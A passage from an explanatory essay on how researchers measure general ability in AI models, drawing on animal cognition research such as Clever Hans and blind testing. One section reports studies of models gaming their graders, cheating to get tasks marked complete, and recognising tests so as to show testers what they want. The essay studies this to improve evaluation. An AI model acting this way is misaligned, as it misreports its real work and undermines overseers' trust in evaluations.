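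The common factor has some predictive value, at least for tasks similar to those in the battery. These studies mostly leave out the checks from animal research that involve an intervention. The AI equivalent of training working memory in mice would be to train a model on one skill and test whether it improves on unrelated ones.

### Ability or achievement

Even if the factor is real and predicts other scores, it may reflect what models have learned more than how well they solve problems. Psychologists make a similar distinction between intelligence and achievement, because a pupil can do well in an exam either by working out the answers or by having already learned them.

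Ilić and Gignac leave this open. They called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence", partly because Gignac had argued elsewhere that a test of intelligence has to be new to whoever takes it. Models learn from so much text that few exam questions are entirely new to them. Most of the 12 tests also relied on knowledge. Two of the three meant to measure reasoning were mathematics tests, and no separate reasoning factor appeared.

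The size of the common factor can't show whether it reflects ability or achievement, because either could produce one. A pupil who reads more will tend to know more history and more biology, and so will a model trained on more text. Marks in Classics and French also reflect achievement, so Spearman's stronger evidence was their correlation with the ability to tell tones apart, which was not a school subject. For AI models, the equivalent would be a correlation between benchmark scores and performance on something developers had not trained them to do.

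Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores rise together.

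The "Claudiness" dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agent tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if improvement in one area carried over to the rest. Even this is not conclusive, since training on such material might also improve a model at other things. Some skills may well carry over while others do not.

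In the deep world, the model with the best benchmark scores will probably also be the best at a task that no developer has worked on, whereas in the contingent world there is little reason to expect this. Epoch AI therefore suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, and whose problems have not leaked into the training data, to see whether it correlates with the rest. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what would count as unusual.

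## Measuring how general a single system is

A model could score high on a common factor by doing very well on half the tests and very badly on the rest, so the factor can't show how general any one model is. The factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that anyone can copy an AI system that is good only at one odd set of problems, and that enough copies would make every other system look unusual. The ADeLe Team, which has developed an alternative, notes that factor analysis won't detect an ability that all the models in a sample have, or that all of them lack, because it produces no differences between them.

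To find out how general one animal or one model is, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the others.

### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of a single system's generality in 2021. By their definition, a fully general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty, and that level can be low. An assistant that could do all simple chores and nothing harder would be completely general, though not very capable. A program that solves some very hard problems but fails trivial ones has low generality.

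The method needs a number for the difficulty of each task, preferably one that comes from the task itself, such as the size of a maze or the number of things to remember. The researchers then plot the subject's success rate, ψ(*h*), which runs from 0 to 1, against difficulty, *h*. Capability is the area under this curve:

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

If a subject solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond, the curve is a single step down and the area is 5. Generality depends on how closely the real curve resembles such a step. To measure this, the researchers weight each success by its difficulty:

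*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

*M* is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. Of all the curves with the same area, the step has the smallest *M*, which is Ψ²/2. Spread measures how far *M* exceeds that minimum, and generality is its inverse:

spread: *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1/*S*

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at every level, half about numbers and half about shapes. An even system solves 90% of both kinds up to difficulty 5 and 10% of both kinds above it. An uneven system solves every number task and no shape task, so it solves 50% of the tasks at every difficulty.

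| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability | 5 | 5 |
| *M* | 15 | 25 |
| Spread | √(30 − 25) = 2.2 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The two systems have the same average and the same capability, but the even one is more than twice as general.

The calculation never used the labels "number" and "shape". That is an advantage, because the tester doesn't have to decide in advance how to sort tasks into domains, a decision that complicated the chimpanzee studies. But a system that succeeded at random on half the tasks at every difficulty would have the same curve as the uneven system. A system with low generality may therefore be specialised or just unreliable, and the tester has to look at the individual failures to find out which.

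The researchers also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1, to compare tests with different difficulty scales. A perfect step scores 1, a flat curve scores 0, and a subject that does worse on easy tasks than on hard ones scores below 0.

### What people, animals and programs scored

In a test of 496 people on 23 mazes, normalised generality averaged 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below zero. Some individuals were very general, even though no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the group's results. An individual can therefore be general on a test even when the group's scores show no dominant common factor.

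Another test asked for the missing letter in a series. The 48 people who took it averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions are real examples of the uneven system. They solved some of the difficult series but failed simple ones built on other patterns, so they were less general than most of the people.

People were also the most general at recognising distorted pictures of objects. One of the six artificial neural networks came second, ahead of the macaques. But on the easiest pictures, people and macaques always scored above 60%, and none of the networks did.

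The lowest average, 0.28, came from ten rats that had to pick out a new odour from up to 72 they had already smelled. The number of odours made little difference to their success. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore doubted that the task measures a working memory with a fixed capacity. The number of odours may equally be a poor measure of how hard the task is for a rat, so a low score may reflect the choice of difficulty scale as much as the subject.

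Some other averages were much higher, at 0.74 for orangutans on physical tasks and 0.83 or 0.88, depending on the method, for AI systems playing video games. But here the researchers had no independent measure of difficulty, so they derived it from how well the subjects or a reference player did. These figures therefore depend on the population again and can't be compared with those for mazes or odours.

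The researchers concluded that people tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, though on at least one benchmark, made up of simple learning tasks, programs were more general than people of similar capability. They also remarked in 2021 that large language models were reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which is roughly what a general system with little capability would look like.

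### Rating each problem for its demands

A single difficulty scale works for mazes, but an exam question can be hard because it needs obscure knowledge, long chains of logic or careful reading. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) therefore rate each problem on 18 scales, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Eleven scales cover basic abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the problem is and how much work it involves, since a model may solve a familiar problem from memory, or fail a set of ten easy sums by getting one wrong.

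Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, a tenth as many people could solve the problem with each step up. A well-known test of whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 problems from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Human raters checked 900 of the ratings, and their consensus agreed with GPT-4o at 0.86 on an index where a score above 0.7 counts as good.

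The researchers then ran 15 language models on the problems. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they plotted its success against the demand on that scale. At each level they left out problems that demanded more than that level on any other scale, so that a failure was less likely to have some other cause. The ability score is the area under the fitted curve, as in the 2021 measure. A model with an ability of 4 has about an even chance of solving a problem at level 4.

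The 18 scores form a profile that can explain results that look contradictory. One of DeepSeek's smaller models scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities on three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical problems in the first benchmark demanded between 0 and 2 on those scales, while those in the second demanded around 4 and sometimes 5. Someone who saw only one of the benchmark scores might conclude that the model can reason or that it can't, depending on which score they saw.

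Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check the benchmarks' construct validity. A benchmark passed if its problems covered a good range of demands on the abilities it was meant to measure and made only low demands on all the others. None met both conditions. The problems in a benchmark of medical calculations, for example, differed mainly in how carefully a model had to scan the text.

Benchmarks that draw on the same abilities will correlate, as Thomson's tests did when they shared dice. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated the demands of 19,535 problems and found that all of them required language and at least 99% required general knowledge. That much overlap could account for part of the common factor in AI scores, though nobody seems to have worked out how much.

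The strongest evidence for the scales is that they help predict which problems a model will solve. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict success from a problem's ratings. They then measured how often the program gave a better chance to a problem the model solved than to one it failed, where guessing would get 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new problems from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks the program had not seen, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the problems did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones, and it lost more than the ratings did on new benchmarks. (Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the result as about 88% accuracy. This appears to be the 0.88 for GPT-4o on the same measure, which is not a percentage of correct predictions.)

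The drop from 0.84 to 0.75 is meaningful, but the ratings clearly still help predict results on unfamiliar material, as a measure of ability should. The predictions used the problems' ratings directly, not the models' profiles, so they are better evidence for the scales than for any particular ability score.

The method's main weakness is a shortage of problems at the top of the scales. Few of the original problems were rated 5 or more, and none of the 19,535 in the workplace study reached 5 on any dimension. The 15 models included OpenAI's o1 but none from 2026. For a current model that solves nearly everything up to level 4, the ability score would depend mostly on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data.

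### Animal tests in a virtual arena

Animals can't answer exam questions, so the Animal-AI Environment allows them to be compared with AI programs by rebuilding laboratory tests for animals as a video game that the programs can play. The player moves around a walled arena, collects green and yellow spheres that stand for food, and avoids red ones.

The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, used 300 of these tests, each in three variants. They came in ten levels, starting with reaching food. Later levels included detours around transparent barriers, mazes with several arms, food that rolls out of sight behind a wall, and food that the program can reach only by using another object as a tool. Entrants could train their programs in the arena with all the objects but did not see the tests beforehand, so the tests were new to the programs, as they usually are to an animal.

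*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition's programs on 40 of the tests, after excluding anyone who could not manage the most basic level. Children earned an average of 61% of the points and programs 34%. The two groups did about equally well at reaching food and choosing the larger reward. Children did clearly better at all eight other levels, though neither group did well at using tools.

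Some failures suggested that the programs had learned narrow solutions. For example, they did much worse at a simple food-finding task when the walls and floor were an unfamiliar colour. The winning program's developers had also rewarded it for moving upwards so that it would seek out ramps, a strategy that is useful in this arena but in few other places.

Voudouris and colleagues also looked at whether scores fell as the levels got harder, which one would expect of a general problem-solver by the same reasoning as in the 2021 measure. The correlation between a level's number and its average score was −0.82 for children and −0.38 for programs, though with only ten levels the programs' correlation could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups is suggestive, but it was smaller across the 40 individual tasks, where the correlations were −0.42 and −0.27. The programs also scored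 so low on many levels that their scores had little room to fall.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested three language models on the same 40 tasks in the game. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since superseded. They passed some of the tasks on the first two levels but few of the others. They never beat the ten best competition programs, and children did better at every level. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

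However, those models were at a disadvantage. Each wrote a short script, such as an instruction to turn 180 degrees, and saw only one image after the script finished, so a model that turned around could miss food to one side. It also had at most 30 scripts per task, while children and the competition programs could adjust their movements continuously. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks, steering may have been harder than the problem the task was meant to pose. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well those models understood the physical world, and no evidence about current models.

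*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes an expanded version of the environment, with buttons and food dispensers, and a library that includes over 12,000 tasks about hidden objects alone. It reports that some experiments were still too difficult for the best systems of early 2025. So far, researchers have used the environment to compare programs with children, not with other animals. Other researchers have tested primates in a different virtual world, but they did not test programs in it. Until animals and programs are tested on the same tasks, researchers can use the environment to find out whether a program passes a test modelled on animal research, but not how it compares with a chimpanzee.

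### Defining general AI by a human profile

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across the full range of human abilities. Some researchers have tried to make this precise by listing those abilities and checking AI against the list. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a hierarchy of abilities that psychologists derived mostly from factor analysis of human test scores. According to the ADeLe Team, the paper then calculates a percentage from the categories. A percentage is easy to track from year to year, but it has the problem that the 2021 measure was meant to solve. A system that is halfway to mastering every ability and a system that has mastered half of them and lacks the rest could both get 50%.

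Google DeepMind's framework, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), scores ten abilities separately: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The paper proposes testing each ability with several kinds of task that developers have not seen. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would take the same tests under the same conditions, and each system would get a percentile on each ability.

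A system below the human median on any of the ten abilities would count as having a significant weakness, which is stricter than it may sound. If people's scores are normally distributed and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, about the top of the usual range for human tests, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten, so a system that met this standard would have a more even profile than most people.

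Burnell and colleagues published the framework without results for any real system. They say that good tests are missing for many of the abilities on the list, especially metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also leave some hard choices to test designers, such as whether to allow internet search. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory.

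Others have used existing scores to place people and models on one scale. A version of the Epoch index from August 2026 includes groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models. A single scale could not fit all the results, because it ranks a person either above or below a model on everything. Most people solve nearly all of certain abstract visual puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The single-scale version therefore left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removed much of the evidence that people are better at some things.

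A second version had four axes. By late August 2026 the best models outperformed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were about level with skilled non-specialists on long practical tasks, and on abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. The fourth axis consisted mostly of older question-answering tests that nobody had given to recent models, so the human lead there was weak evidence that people were still better.

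These placements are rough. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the analysis produced a single set of axes only after the researchers added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, though in those runs the best AI models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The split between puzzles and science questions is visible in the raw scores even without the analysis, so a claim that an AI system is "human-level" needs to specify the kind of task.

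### Whether a human list is biased

Testing AI against a list of human abilities could distort the assessment, just as human-centred tasks can distort the ranking of species. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue in *Just aware enough* that the goal of human-level performance unfairly assumes a single dimension. They compare this to assessing crows and octopuses, whose bodies and social lives differ so much that a fair test must consider what each animal needs to know.

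Burnell and colleagues give several reasons for using human abilities anyway. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied them for decades, so established theories and methods already exist. Matching them all would be a historic milestone and have obvious practical uses. The framework covers only what a system can do, not whether it does it the way people do. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human abilities may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines already have some abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

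These reasons are good if the claim is that a system can do whatever people can do, since a list of human abilities is what that claim is about. They are much weaker if the claim is that a system is general without qualification, because such a list can't show what it leaves out.

The ADeLe scales were an attempt at a less human-centred list of abilities. Zhou and colleagues drew on research on animals and AI as well as human psychology, and they deliberately did not copy the human hierarchy of abilities. They count two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two go together in people. But they also required that people be able to understand every scale, and they acknowledge in a supplement to the paper that all such lists are "culture-laden".

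The levels are more human-centred than the list, since they depend on how many people could solve a problem. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) goes further and uses a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed. This gives "human-level" a definite meaning, but it ranks tasks in an odd order for anything that isn't human. A trained dog can follow a scent trail that no person could, a task above the top of the scale, but would fail to add two and three, a task near the bottom. Its generality would be very low by the 2021 measure, partly because the scale is based on what people find hard.

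Some of the unevenness people notice in AI models may arise in the same way. A measure of difficulty based on the tasks themselves would avoid this, but it would have to cover tasks as different as following a scent trail and doing arithmetic. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues thought in 2021 that such a universal measure might be possible, and left it to future research.

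## Clever Hans and testing without cues

Researchers who calculate common factors, difficulty curves or ability profiles start from a table of right and wrong answers and assume that the subject worked out the right ones. They could do the same calculations if someone in the room were accidentally giving the answers away. The subject might even look very general, since a helper who knows arithmetic, spelling and music can help with all three.

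Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, a retired mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for four years. In 1904, Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist at the University of Berlin, worked out how Hans produced his answers. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the tests in enough detail to show why each was needed.

### What the horse did, and what the commission found

Hans answered by tapping with his right forefoot, by moving his head, or by walking over to an object. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped 9 and then 10. He gave the factors of 28, named the date of the following Friday when told that the eighth fell on a Tuesday, spelled words with a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

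Fraud seemed unlikely, because von Osten charged nothing and Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men met to find out whether there was a trick. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes, another his right hand, and so on, while the circus manager watched his behaviour as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. The commission reported that von Osten was not signalling on purpose, and that it could also rule out unintentional signs of the familiar kinds.

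Later accounts, including *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, often state that the commission declared the horse's abilities genuine. Stumpf complained about this misreading at the time. The commission had taken no position on whether Hans could think, and it had asked for a proper scientific investigation. The commission's weakness was that it relied on experts to spot the cue. The circus manager knew the signals trainers use, so he could rule out only those.

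One of the commission's own tests hinted that Hans was responding to onlookers. The explorer Schillings, an acquaintance of von Osten's, gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who hadn't heard the number, then came in and asked Hans to do a calculation with it. Hans usually tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst later suggested that some of the onlookers still had that number in mind and that Hans was responding to one of them, but he never got the chance to check.

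### Questions nobody present could answer

Pfungst and Stumpf began their own experiments that October, in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. They first asked Hans questions whose answers nobody present knew. To test whether he could read numerals, for example, they held up a card that only the horse could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

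They alternated these tests with ones in which the questioner did know the answer. If Hans had been tired, stubborn or upset by the tent, he should have done badly on both.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
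| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For one word in the spelling test, Pfungst had learned where *a* and *s* stood in the table of letters, but not where any of the other letters did. Hans got *a* and *s* right and every other letter wrong.

Keeping the answer from the questioner wasn't enough if someone else nearby knew it. When Pfungst asked Hans which days of the week certain dates fell on, Hans got 4 out of 14 right, but the groom was standing nearby and knew those four answers. Hans failed with more distant dates, which the groom couldn't work out either.

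Von Osten believed that Hans failed when a questioner didn't know the answer because Hans could tell, lost respect for him and started playing about. The failures alone can't refute that explanation. They show that Hans needed something from a person who knew the answer, but it could have been a signal or, as von Osten thought, a reason to take the question seriously.

### Finding the signal

Pfungst next tried to find out which sense Hans was using. He put large blinkers on the horse and stood where Hans could hear him but not see him. Hans strained so hard to see him that Pfungst counted separately the tests in which he might have succeeded. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, 6% of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't, and 18% of the 11 doubtful ones.

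An earlier attempt with smaller blinkers could easily have misled Pfungst, because they did not reliably block Hans's view. Hans got 24% right in the 25 tests in which he definitely could not see the questioner, but 72% in another 39 in which he might have. If Pfungst had counted all 64 as tests without sight, as von Osten did, Hans would have scored about 53% and seemed not to need to see anyone. A Berlin newspaper did report that Hans could answer correctly in blinkers.

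By then Pfungst was watching von Osten closely, and he eventually noticed small movements that the commission had missed. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten raised his head a little, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it.

If this was the signal, Hans should have done worse when the questioner stood further away. In 70 tests at different distances, he responded accurately up to three and a half metres. Between four and four and a half metres he got only a third right, and beyond that he got none right. Von Osten asked the questions in most of these tests and thought they were about the horse's hearing, so he had no reason to change how he moved.

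Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. When he bent his head without asking anything, Hans began to tap in 29 of 30 tests. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until 14, Hans tapped 14. This rules out von Osten's explanation, because the questioner knew the right answer and Hans still followed the movement.

Even the details that had seemed most intelligent came from the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned further forward when they expected a long count, and Hans responded by tapping faster, which made him look eager to finish. Pfungst could make him speed up in the middle of a count by leaning further himself. Hans's mistakes also fitted this explanation. When he had to fetch a cloth of a particular colour from a row, von Osten unknowingly turned towards the right one. Hans made 63 errors with von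 Osten, and in 73% of them he chose the cloth next to the right one. If he had been confusing colours, he would have mixed up similar shades wherever they lay.

Finally, Pfungst played the part of the horse in the laboratory. He asked people to concentrate on a number while he tapped with his hand and watched them for a sign to stop. All but two of the 25 people he tested made the same involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre. He then asked 12 people to think of a word such as "up", "left" or "no", chosen from a set of four or six, and guessed the word from their movements. He was right in 73% of 350 tests, while random guessing would have been right in a quarter at most. So almost anyone, not just von Osten, might have given Hans the answers.

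The design works because it varies what the questioner knows separately from what the horse can see. A horse that could calculate should succeed in any combination of the two. Hans succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer and was in view. He therefore needed the cue, and the tests with deliberate false signals showed that it was enough.

The experiments show what Hans had learned, but they are weak evidence of what a horse might learn from a teacher who didn't give the answers away. Von Osten gave Hans bread and carrots for stopping at the right tap, and watching von Osten was a much easier way to earn them than learning arithmetic. Stumpf's further conclusion therefore doesn't follow. He thought that if four years of such patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought, horses and animals below them probably had none.

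### Dogs, their handlers and an ape who signed

Researchers now call a test blind if whoever interacts with the subject doesn't know the right answer. Testers who know the story of Clever Hans still need blind tests, because people can't suppress movements they don't know they are making. Pfungst found that even people he had told about the cues had great difficulty stopping them.

The problem matters outside the laboratory too. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) had 18 dog-and-handler teams search for drugs or explosives where there were none, so every alert was false. In some searches, the researchers told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the scent's location. In some, they hid sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs. According to a passage from the paper in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, the total number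 of alerts was similar in all conditions, but more came at the spots marked for the handlers than at the spots that interested the dogs.

This could happen in two ways. A handler who expects a find might slow down or turn towards the paper, and the dog might respond to that, as Hans would have. Or the dog might sniff around as usual, and the handler might mistake this for an alert. Because the handler announces the alerts, counting them can't show which of these happened. Not telling the handler where to expect a find prevents both.

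DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) followed this up in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*. They had 59 teams search three areas, the last of them empty, and told only some of the handlers that there were exactly two targets. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the amateur teams gave a false alert. The researchers found no difference between informed and uninformed handlers.

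This result is less reassuring than it looks, because informed handlers were no less likely than the others to say they had expected a target in the last area. If the information didn't change what handlers expected, we can't learn much from the study about the effect of expectations. Handlers may have had a good reason to ignore the information. Many teams had missed an earlier target and weren't told at the time, so a handler who had found only one could reasonably think the second was still to come. In a further experiment, teams were about equally accurate whether a judge who knew the answer watched them or faced the wall. That is some evidence that the dogs were not picking up cues from the judge, though each team did only one search of each kind.

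The chimpanzee Nim is a harder case, because the disputed ability was conversation. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace and a series of teachers taught Nim signs from American Sign Language. Nim produced thousands of combinations of signs, with regularities that looked like the beginnings of grammar. Terrace then studied the videotapes and changed his mind. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979) reported that most of Nim's utterances were prompted by what his teacher had just signed, and that Nim interrupted far more than a child does.

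Other ape researchers replied by blaming the teaching, saying Nim had had too many teachers and too much drill. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Page Yeager later found some support for this: Nim signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation than in sessions run like lessons. But spontaneous signing could still be a string of requests without grammar, so their result weakens the charge of prompting more than it supports the claim that he made sentences.

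A tester can check an ape's vocabulary blind by showing the ape pictures that the person reading its signs can't see. Conversation can't be tested this way, because the partner knows what he has just said. The best alternative is to record everything and check whether the ape's signs appeared in the partner's previous turn.

### What counts as a cue for a machine

A language model can't see its questioner's head, but it can get information about the right answer in other ways. In the same lecture, Mitchell argues that control experiments to check for this are perhaps the most important thing AI researchers could borrow from psychology, and that AI researchers have largely ignored such experiments.

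The most direct leak occurs when test problems appear in the training data, and researchers can control for it by using unpublished problems. François Chollet wrote 1,000 grid puzzles for a benchmark called ARC, published 800 and kept 200 back. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of 100 that was only "semi-private". Puzzles are hard to keep fully secret when a model runs on its company's computers, because testers have to send them there. Still, it's unlikely that o3 had simply memorised the answers. Private problems don't show whether a model has practised on very similar ones. To test for that, researchers need to alter the problems.

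The options in a multiple-choice test can reveal the answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and its writers took more care over the right answers, so the longest option is correct 40 times. A program that always picks the longest option will score 40% without reading the questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Testers can check for this by showing a model the options without the questions. If it scores above 25%, the options contain a cue.

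That would not prove the model relies on the cue when it can also read the question. Pfungst had the same problem after he discovered the head movements, since Hans might also have been able to count. He solved it by making the cue point to the wrong answer, and a tester could do the same by making a wrong option the longest.

The person asking can also give hints, particularly in follow-up questions. When Hans made a mistake, von Osten would ask by how many units he had gone wrong, and Hans nearly always corrected himself. Anyone who understood German could tell from the question that the answer was wrong. Von Osten also called out when Hans was about to pick up the wrong cloth. Hans got 37% of 103 cloth tests right without any calls, and the calls brought the total up to 54%. He could benefit from them without knowing any colours, because a call made him move on to the next cloth and von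 Osten stopped calling when he reached the right one.

People do something similar when they ask a chatbot "Are you sure?" only after a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right, and treats this question as a sign to pick one of the other three options at random. It will correct a third of its mistakes and finish with 73%, although it knows no more than before. Testers can prevent this by choosing the follow-up questions in advance and asking them after every answer, right or wrong. The same model would then abandon its correct answers too, and its score would fall to 13%.

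The first question can also contain a cue. A tester who asks a model to find the mistake in a proof has told it that there is one, so a fair test would use the same wording for sound and faulty proofs.

The person marking the answers can also introduce bias. A marker who knows that an essay came from an impressive new model may find insights in it that they would have missed in a student's essay, much as a dog handler may mistake ordinary sniffing for an alert. Testers can prevent this by mixing answers from people and models and removing the names. But this only removes the effect of the marker's expectations, and a model may still have learned to write the kind of answers that markers like.

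### Models that side with the grader

Developers train many models by having an automatic grader score their answers and reinforcing whatever scores well. They hope the model will learn to do the task, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good work, nobody could tell from the model's behaviour which it had learned. Similarly, when Hans's questioner knew the answer, nobody could tell from the horse's behaviour whether he had worked it out himself or was responding to the questioner's cues.

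Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewarded. They used versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

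So the model's beliefs about its grader made much more difference late in training. On a set of coding tasks, beliefs about what other people wanted gained little or no influence over the same period, so the model had not simply become more suggestible. OpenAI did not release these versions of the model, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Even so, the result resembles what Pfungst found when he asked Hans for 13 taps and stayed bent over until 20.

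Some models also cheat by getting a task marked as complete without properly doing it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it had tested for cheating did so (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often models cheat across 25 scenarios that the company keeps private. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

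With differences this large, two models could get the same score on a test of practical tasks even if one had done much less of the work. Testers can't correct for this by subtracting the cheating rate, because a model that cheats often in these scenarios may cheat more or less in others. They have to check for cheating on the test they are using. They also need to interpret a low rate with care. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a choice between grader and user as a test, and then chose what they thought the testers wanted to see.

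### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

Pfungst took care that nobody in the courtyard knew the answer. Forecasting contests don't need this precaution, because nobody knows the answer when the question is asked. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which bots (programs built on AI models) answer questions about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The answer can't be in the training data, the person who wrote the question can't hint at it, and trying to please the grader doesn't help, because forecasts are scored against what happens.

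The bots have done well under these conditions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, Ben Wilson compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to much the same conclusion from a separate contest, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

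This is some of the best evidence that AI models can do a demanding task without leaked answers, but it covers only one kind of task. The protection against leaks also requires that the events haven't happened yet. Some researchers save time by asking models about past events, and then an article in the training data or a careless internet search can reveal the answer.

Even in a live contest, a bot may be able to see what better-informed people think. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current prediction market price for some of its questions. The price reflects the judgement of everyone who has bet on the outcome, so a bot could do well by copying it, without any judgement of its own. Using the price is sensible when the aim is only a good forecast, but the price is a cue when the aim is to find out whether the bot can reason about the world. The fair comparison is then with a program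 that only copies the price.

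## Task-specific solutions in animals and how they were exposed

Clever Hans got his answers from people. An animal can also do well without help and still lack the ability being tested, if the task itself has a shortcut. Blind testing doesn't catch this, because the tester isn't giving cues.

In 1967 D. N. Farrer reported on three chimpanzees he had trained in matching-to-sample, a task in which the animal sees a sample picture and then picks the same picture from several choices. They were right more than 90% of the time, according to *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, a paper on what people who test language models could learn from animal research. But the chimpanzees went on choosing correctly when Farrer didn't show them the sample. *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey* (Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos, 1975) explains that they had memorised which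 picture to press in each display. Farrer had used only 24 problems (*Position* gives the number as 17), and in each one the same four choices always appeared in the same places, with the same one correct. Shuffling the order of the problems made no difference, but the chimpanzees' scores dropped when Farrer faded out parts of a display or replaced the symbols with mirror images.

### Matching without the sample

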